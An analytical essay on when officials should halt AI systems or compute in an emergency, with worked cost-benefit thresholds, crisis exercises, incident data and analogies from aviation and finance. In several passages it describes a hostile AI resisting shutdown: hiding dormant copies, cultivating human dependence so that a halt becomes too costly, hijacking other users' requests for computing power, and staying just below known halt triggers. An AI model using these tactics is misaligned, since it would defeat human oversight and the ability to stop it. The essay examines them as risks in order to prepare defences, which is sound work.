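Suppose the emergency would cause $100 billion of damage. A narrow halt of the suspected servers would cost $0.1 billion and avert half of it. A broad halt of a million accelerators would cost $20 billion and avert 90 per cent. (A two-week halt would cost about that much if customers pay $72 million a day for the chips and each dollar of lost rent leads to $20 in total losses.)

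The narrow halt is worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency is above 0.1 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2 per cent. For the broad halt the threshold is 20 / (0.9 × 100), or about 22 per cent.

The 22 per cent threshold applies only if the alternative is to do nothing. If the official could order the narrow halt instead, the broad halt would cost another $19.9 billion and, in a real emergency, avert another $40 billion in losses. The emergency would have to be about 50 per cent likely for the broad halt to be worth the extra cost.

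| Probability that the emergency is real | Average net gain, narrow halt | Average net gain, broad halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.05 billion | −$19.9 billion | No halt |
| 10% | $4.9 billion | −$11 billion | Narrow |
| 30% | $14.9 billion | $7 billion | Narrow |
| 50% | $24.9 billion | $25 billion | About equal |
| 80% | $39.9 billion | $52 billion | Broad |

Having a narrow option thus more than doubles the probability the official needs before ordering the broad halt. This higher threshold is right only if the narrow halt works as well as the official thinks. If investigators have mostly picked the wrong servers and the narrow halt would avert only 5 per cent of the loss, the broad halt becomes the better choice at a probability of about 23 per cent.

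The thresholds fall sharply as the possible loss grows.

| Loss if nobody intervenes | Narrow halt, against doing nothing | Broad halt, against doing nothing | Broad halt, against the narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 22% | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 2.2% | 5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.002% | 0.22% | 0.5% |

In the top row, the broad halt costs more than the emergency, so it would not be justified even if the emergency were certain. In the bottom row, a 1 per cent chance of the emergency is enough to justify the halt. Two officials who agree about the evidence and the cost of an outage could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how bad the emergency could get.

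### Waiting, false alarms and other people's money

The rule treats the halt as a single decision, but an official can often try the narrow halt first and order the broad one only if the danger is real and the narrow halt fails. Suppose the narrow halt has an even chance of ending the emergency completely, and the official can tell afterwards whether it has. If the chance of a real emergency is 30 per cent and waiting does no harm, trying the narrow halt first gains $23.9 billion on average, compared with $14.9 billion for the narrow halt alone and $7 billion for an immediate broad halt.

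Waiting to see whether the narrow halt works may do harm, however. If it has an 80 per cent chance of working, trying it first is still better than an immediate broad halt unless the wait would allow about $30 billion of extra damage in the cases where it fails. A system copying itself into power stations might do that much damage in an afternoon, but a slow fraud would not.

False alarms affect the decision by lowering p, the probability that the emergency is real. Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of real emergencies but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. After an alarm, the chance of a real emergency is only about 9 per cent, because there are so many more ordinary days. With $100 billion at stake, that justifies the narrow halt but not the broad one. If a second, independent monitor of the same quality also raised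 the alarm, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent, which would justify either halt.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI companies, with a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering a model's answers, and a high threshold for shutdown. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too.

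An official ordering a halt will not know C either, because it depends on how long the halt lasts. Gruetzemacher argues that the authorities should not relax a halt until they have eliminated any dormant copies. If the two-week halt in the example lasted six weeks, its cost would rise to $60 billion and its threshold to 67 per cent. A hostile system might therefore make the halt harder to sustain by staying hidden.

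The rule also counts everyone's gains and losses, but whoever decides may bear few of them. Suppose a developer would pay $2 billion of the broad halt's $20 billion cost, but only $5 billion of a $100 billion disaster, because it would go bankrupt before paying more. Its threshold would be 2 / (0.9 × 5), or 44 per cent, twice society's threshold.

Officials don't personally pay for an outage or a disaster, but they can lose their jobs over either. After a successful halt, the public sees the cancelled appointments and failed payments but not the disaster it prevented. That would make a cautious official slow to act. An official who expected blame only for disasters would be biased toward halting.

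### Why an expensive halt may never be used

A halt protects people only if someone is willing to order it in time. The more services it would interrupt, the more evidence an official will want before ordering it. A dangerous system can use that delay to spread or to hide the evidence. On this argument, a switch that would also shut down software that hospitals and banks use gives little protection, however well it works, because nobody will use it until the danger is obvious.

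Gruetzemacher accepts that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable. Preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power therefore also makes a halt more credible. A hostile AI system could then rely less on people hesitating, which might deter it. Gruetzemacher does not test this reasoning on real decision-makers.

#### Dependence raises the threshold

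The cost of halting a system grows as people come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours in 2016 because it sent offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which was built for scientists but invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawals to become harder as models gain more users and more sensitive uses, because customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators will press companies to keep them running.

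In the example, growing dependence could raise the cost of the broad halt from $20 billion to $60 billion, which would raise the threshold from 22 to 67 per cent. The threshold reaches 100 per cent at $90 billion, and above that cost the halt is not worthwhile for an emergency of this size, even if everyone agrees that it is real.

An AI system that aimed to avoid being halted could encourage people to depend on it without threatening anyone. It could do its work cheaply and well, recommend itself for more tasks, and advise a hospital that it no longer needed a second radiologist at night. A useful system without that aim would have much the same effect, so the hospital could not tell from its growing dependence which kind of system it had.

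Gruetzemacher calls the gradual version "slow capture", in which, over several years, people hand over important work, lose the skills to do it themselves and let oversight lapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat accumulated dependence as a route to permanent loss of human control that need not begin with a sudden disaster. But they stress that delegating work does not by itself cause such a loss, because people may keep the right to make the important decisions, other ways of doing the work and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. An organisation that regularly practises working without its AI system keeps C down because it retains another way of doing the work.

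#### What developers stand to lose

The developer is usually the first able to act, but O'Brien and colleagues describe several reasons it might not. Withdrawing a model breaks customers' software, which damages the company's reputation. The company also loses revenue during the outage, and some customers may leave for good. If its contracts do not clearly allow a withdrawal, customers may sue. A less careful competitor can keep selling its own model and take the business. The company may also doubt that a withdrawal would achieve much if a freely downloadable model will soon be able to do the same things.

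These pressures can affect companies long before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will build inadequate shutdown systems or set the bar for using them too high. Colgan and colleagues list a developer's commercial or legal concerns among the reasons the early steps of an emergency response might fail.

Some remedies can be written into contracts. A developer can exclude emergencies from its uptime guarantees and offer customers credit for the hours they lose. The competitive problem needs rules that apply to every company, or regulators who reward caution, because one company cannot solve it alone.

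Another remedy is to decide in advance who may order a halt. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. When more than 3 per cent of answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends the service for all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security staff work out that someone or something has hacked the requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's written plan lets the head of the security shift order a full shutdown without waking anyone.

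The scenario is invented, and the 2023 paper analyses incentives but does not measure how companies behave. OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 only partly fits that analysis. The company halted the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion at its own expense, but only after confirming that its agents were responsible, when p was no longer in doubt.

### Objections to the argument from cost

One reply is that far more is at stake in a serious AI emergency than the cost of an outage. If $10 trillion is at risk, a $20 billion halt is worth its cost whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.22 per cent, and an official who refused because of the disruption would be making a mistake.

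The arithmetic is correct, but it implies many false alarms. At a probability of 0.22 per cent, the authority would order about 450 broad halts for each real emergency, at a total cost of $9 trillion. The rule assumes that the 450th halt would cost the same as the first and that people would still obey it. Neither is likely, because customers would move their work to chips beyond the authority's reach and legislators would take the power away. Very high stakes are a strong reason to order a broad halt once or twice on weak evidence, but doing so routinely would not work.

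Narrow halts avoid much of this difficulty, and their low thresholds let officials act on weak evidence. However, a halt that costs little can be ordered too readily. At the narrow halt's threshold of 0.2 per cent, 499 of every 500 halts are false alarms. Halting at that threshold may be worthwhile on average, but each false alarm interrupts customers who have done nothing wrong. If those customers have no right to compensation or appeal, the person who orders the halts has little reason to be careful. A government could also use narrow halts to pressure a company, and a company could fake evidence to have a rival's servers shut down.

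Charging the cost to whoever orders a halt would discourage careless halts, but also necessary ones. Compensating customers from a public fund and reviewing each halt afterwards would protect them without charging the official on duty for a reasonable mistake.

### Measures that could cost more than they save

The most extreme measures would damage infrastructure worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might conceivably carry out quickly and alone against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

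The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that exposing the whole contiguous United States to a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres might survive, though the electricity grid might not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

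Shutting down the internet would cause less permanent damage but might not work. Twelve organisations, nine headquartered in the United States, run the root servers, the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all of them stopped, stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, a capable AI system could still use the numerical addresses directly, while most people could not. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. With either method, the AI system would still be running on the machines it had already reached.

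The third option is to release specialised software that hunts the rogue system or competes with it for computing power. This software would do less collateral damage, but nobody has built it, and it might itself get out of control.

These measures have an enormous C and an uncertain e. If one of them cost $10 trillion and had a 10 per cent chance of working, the emergency would have to threaten more than $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, to justify using it, even if the emergency was certainly real. The simple rule also fails here because it treats C as independent of L. Destroying electricity and communications could increase L, since people would need both to fight whatever survived. Vermeer's test is whether the pulse would harm the AI system more than it would harm people's ability to keep responding to it.

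Vermeer concludes that none of the three global measures is likely to be reliable, and notes that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse if the authorities know where their target is. The paper does not analyse power cuts because it covers only measures with global reach. But the comparison suggests that a government without narrower tools could have to choose between a disastrous response and none.

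The official may have few options between halting one data centre and halting whole cloud regions. Gruetzemacher suspects that an emergency that extends beyond one data centre would seldom involve just two or three, because the system would probably already be spread across many.

### What players chose in crisis exercises

RAND's exercises offer some evidence of how people might weigh such a choice. Smith and colleagues ran a two-hour scenario four times in 2025, with about 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles by taking over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems.

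In all four runs, the participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such equipment. They asked instead how to shut down the riskiest systems and requested a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. They expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects but did not know how large, and wanted estimates. They were being asked to decide without a value for C in the rule.

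They still regarded isolating data centres that might be compromised as a "no-regret" step, worth taking whoever was behind the attack. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they also favoured more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Once they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

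The exercise gives only modest support to the claim that selective options make action easier. The players doubted that a wide shutdown was possible and also worried about its cost, so the exercise cannot separate the effects of the two concerns. Their targets were mostly robots, vehicles and infrastructure rather than accelerators. Players in a two-hour game also don't face the real consequences of a shutdown, such as having to answer to the relatives of a patient who died during the outage.

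In another exercise, which a participant describes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, the players chose a broad halt despite the cost. The game took place in Washington and used the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. After an AI system had conspicuously gone rogue, the players shut down AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. They still lost, because the lockdown took a few months of game time and by then a highly capable system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere.

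The result depended on the players' judgement that such a system would regain power, so it is not a prediction. But it illustrates a weakness in treating willingness to halt as the main problem. The players accepted the full cost of a broad halt and got little for it because they were too slow. In the rule, this means a high C and a low e.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

The largest set of real cases comes from Perez, who took 1,400 incidents from a May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. After Perez excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

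| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technology to stop it existed, but the legal or institutional means to require its use did not | 506 | 42% |
| The technology to stop it did not exist | 126 | 10% |

In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, usually by withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and technical cutoffs built into the systems stopped the other 32.

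Perez's study is weaker evidence that people are reluctant to halt AI than it first appears, because its categories record whether a stop was available but not why people failed to use it. The study therefore doesn't show whether cost deterred people in many or few of the 340 cases where a stop was available, or whether cost explains why nobody had built or authorised a stop in some of the others.

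Most of the incidents are also unlike the emergencies that would justify halting accelerators. They are mainly deepfakes, false information, defamation and biased decisions, and only about a tenth involve systems that act with much independence. The definition of a stop is also strict. When a robot guard at a California shopping mall knocked over a small child in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

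The data probably exaggerate how rarely stops happen, because a catalogue of harms leaves out many dangers that someone quietly stopped in time. The two AI models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The split between missing law and missing technology also depends heavily on a decision to classify most deepfakes as legal failures.

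One finding counts at least mildly against the argument from cost. People stopped 32 per cent of the systems that acted independently, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary tools. Perez cannot say whether this is because such systems are more dangerous or because institutions are warier of them. Whether a system acted independently was also among the study's least reliable classifications.

### Costly halts in other fields

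Perez cites the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a broad halt. In March 2019, after a second fatal crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing and its customers billions of dollars.

The agency had been slower after the first crash, in October 2018. It estimated then that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in the second crash. As the argument from cost predicts, officials chose a cheap, limited measure first and ordered the expensive one only when the danger had become hard to deny.

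Companies under cyberattack have sometimes acted much faster. In May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on the company's office network. A control-room supervisor ordered the whole pipeline to stop in case the attackers reached the computers that ran it. Staff had shut down all 5,500 miles little more than an hour after the note was found. The company began restarting the pipeline five days later, and by then drivers had emptied many filling stations. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls.

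At the end of August 2025, Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems to contain an attack and stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations.

So a large cost does not always prevent a halt. Both companies knew they were under attack and were unsure only how far the attack had gone. They were also protecting their own equipment. At Colonial, the supervisor already had the authority to stop the line, much like the head of the security shift in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. An official deciding whether to halt a company's accelerators would have none of these advantages. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a company that hesitates and suffers no harm seldom makes the news.

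#### Automatic halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have automated much of the decision to halt trading. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The 7 per cent rule halted the market four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Nobody had to judge whether the emergency was real, and each pause was short enough to tolerate.

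China's stock market circuit breaker shows that a halt can also create the problem it is meant to prevent. Under a rule that took effect in January 2016, a 5 per cent fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days. The second time, trading lasted less than half an hour, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt stopped them from selling. The regulator then suspended the rule. An AI system with exact information about what would trigger a halt might similarly copy itself just before reaching the limit, or stay slightly below it.

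Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. If a system is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher prefers that people authorise each escalation. A false alarm that shut down power or other essential infrastructure would usually do too much harm to leave that decision to an automatic rule.

### The withdrawal of June 2026 as a test

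The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of officials halting an advanced AI service despite the disruption. They acted about a day after Amazon's warning, and either accepted or wanted a worldwide withdrawal. The case is evidence against the view that governments will never interrupt a popular AI system.

However, the conditions favoured a halt. Fable 5 was only three days old, so C was low, and Anthropic and its customers, rather than the officials, bore the cost.

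The episode is at least as good an example of a low-cost halt used too readily. If, as Anthropic's tests indicated, other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, withdrawing these two averted little of the danger. The government's tests may have shown something worse, but it has not published them. The fraction e matters as much as the cost C. If a halt averts 1 per cent of a loss instead of 50 per cent, its threshold is 50 times as high.

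In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 until July at the government's request. Perez reports that the arrangement was voluntary and that the company complied under protest. Holding back an unreleased model is even less disruptive, since no hospital or bank has built anything on it yet.
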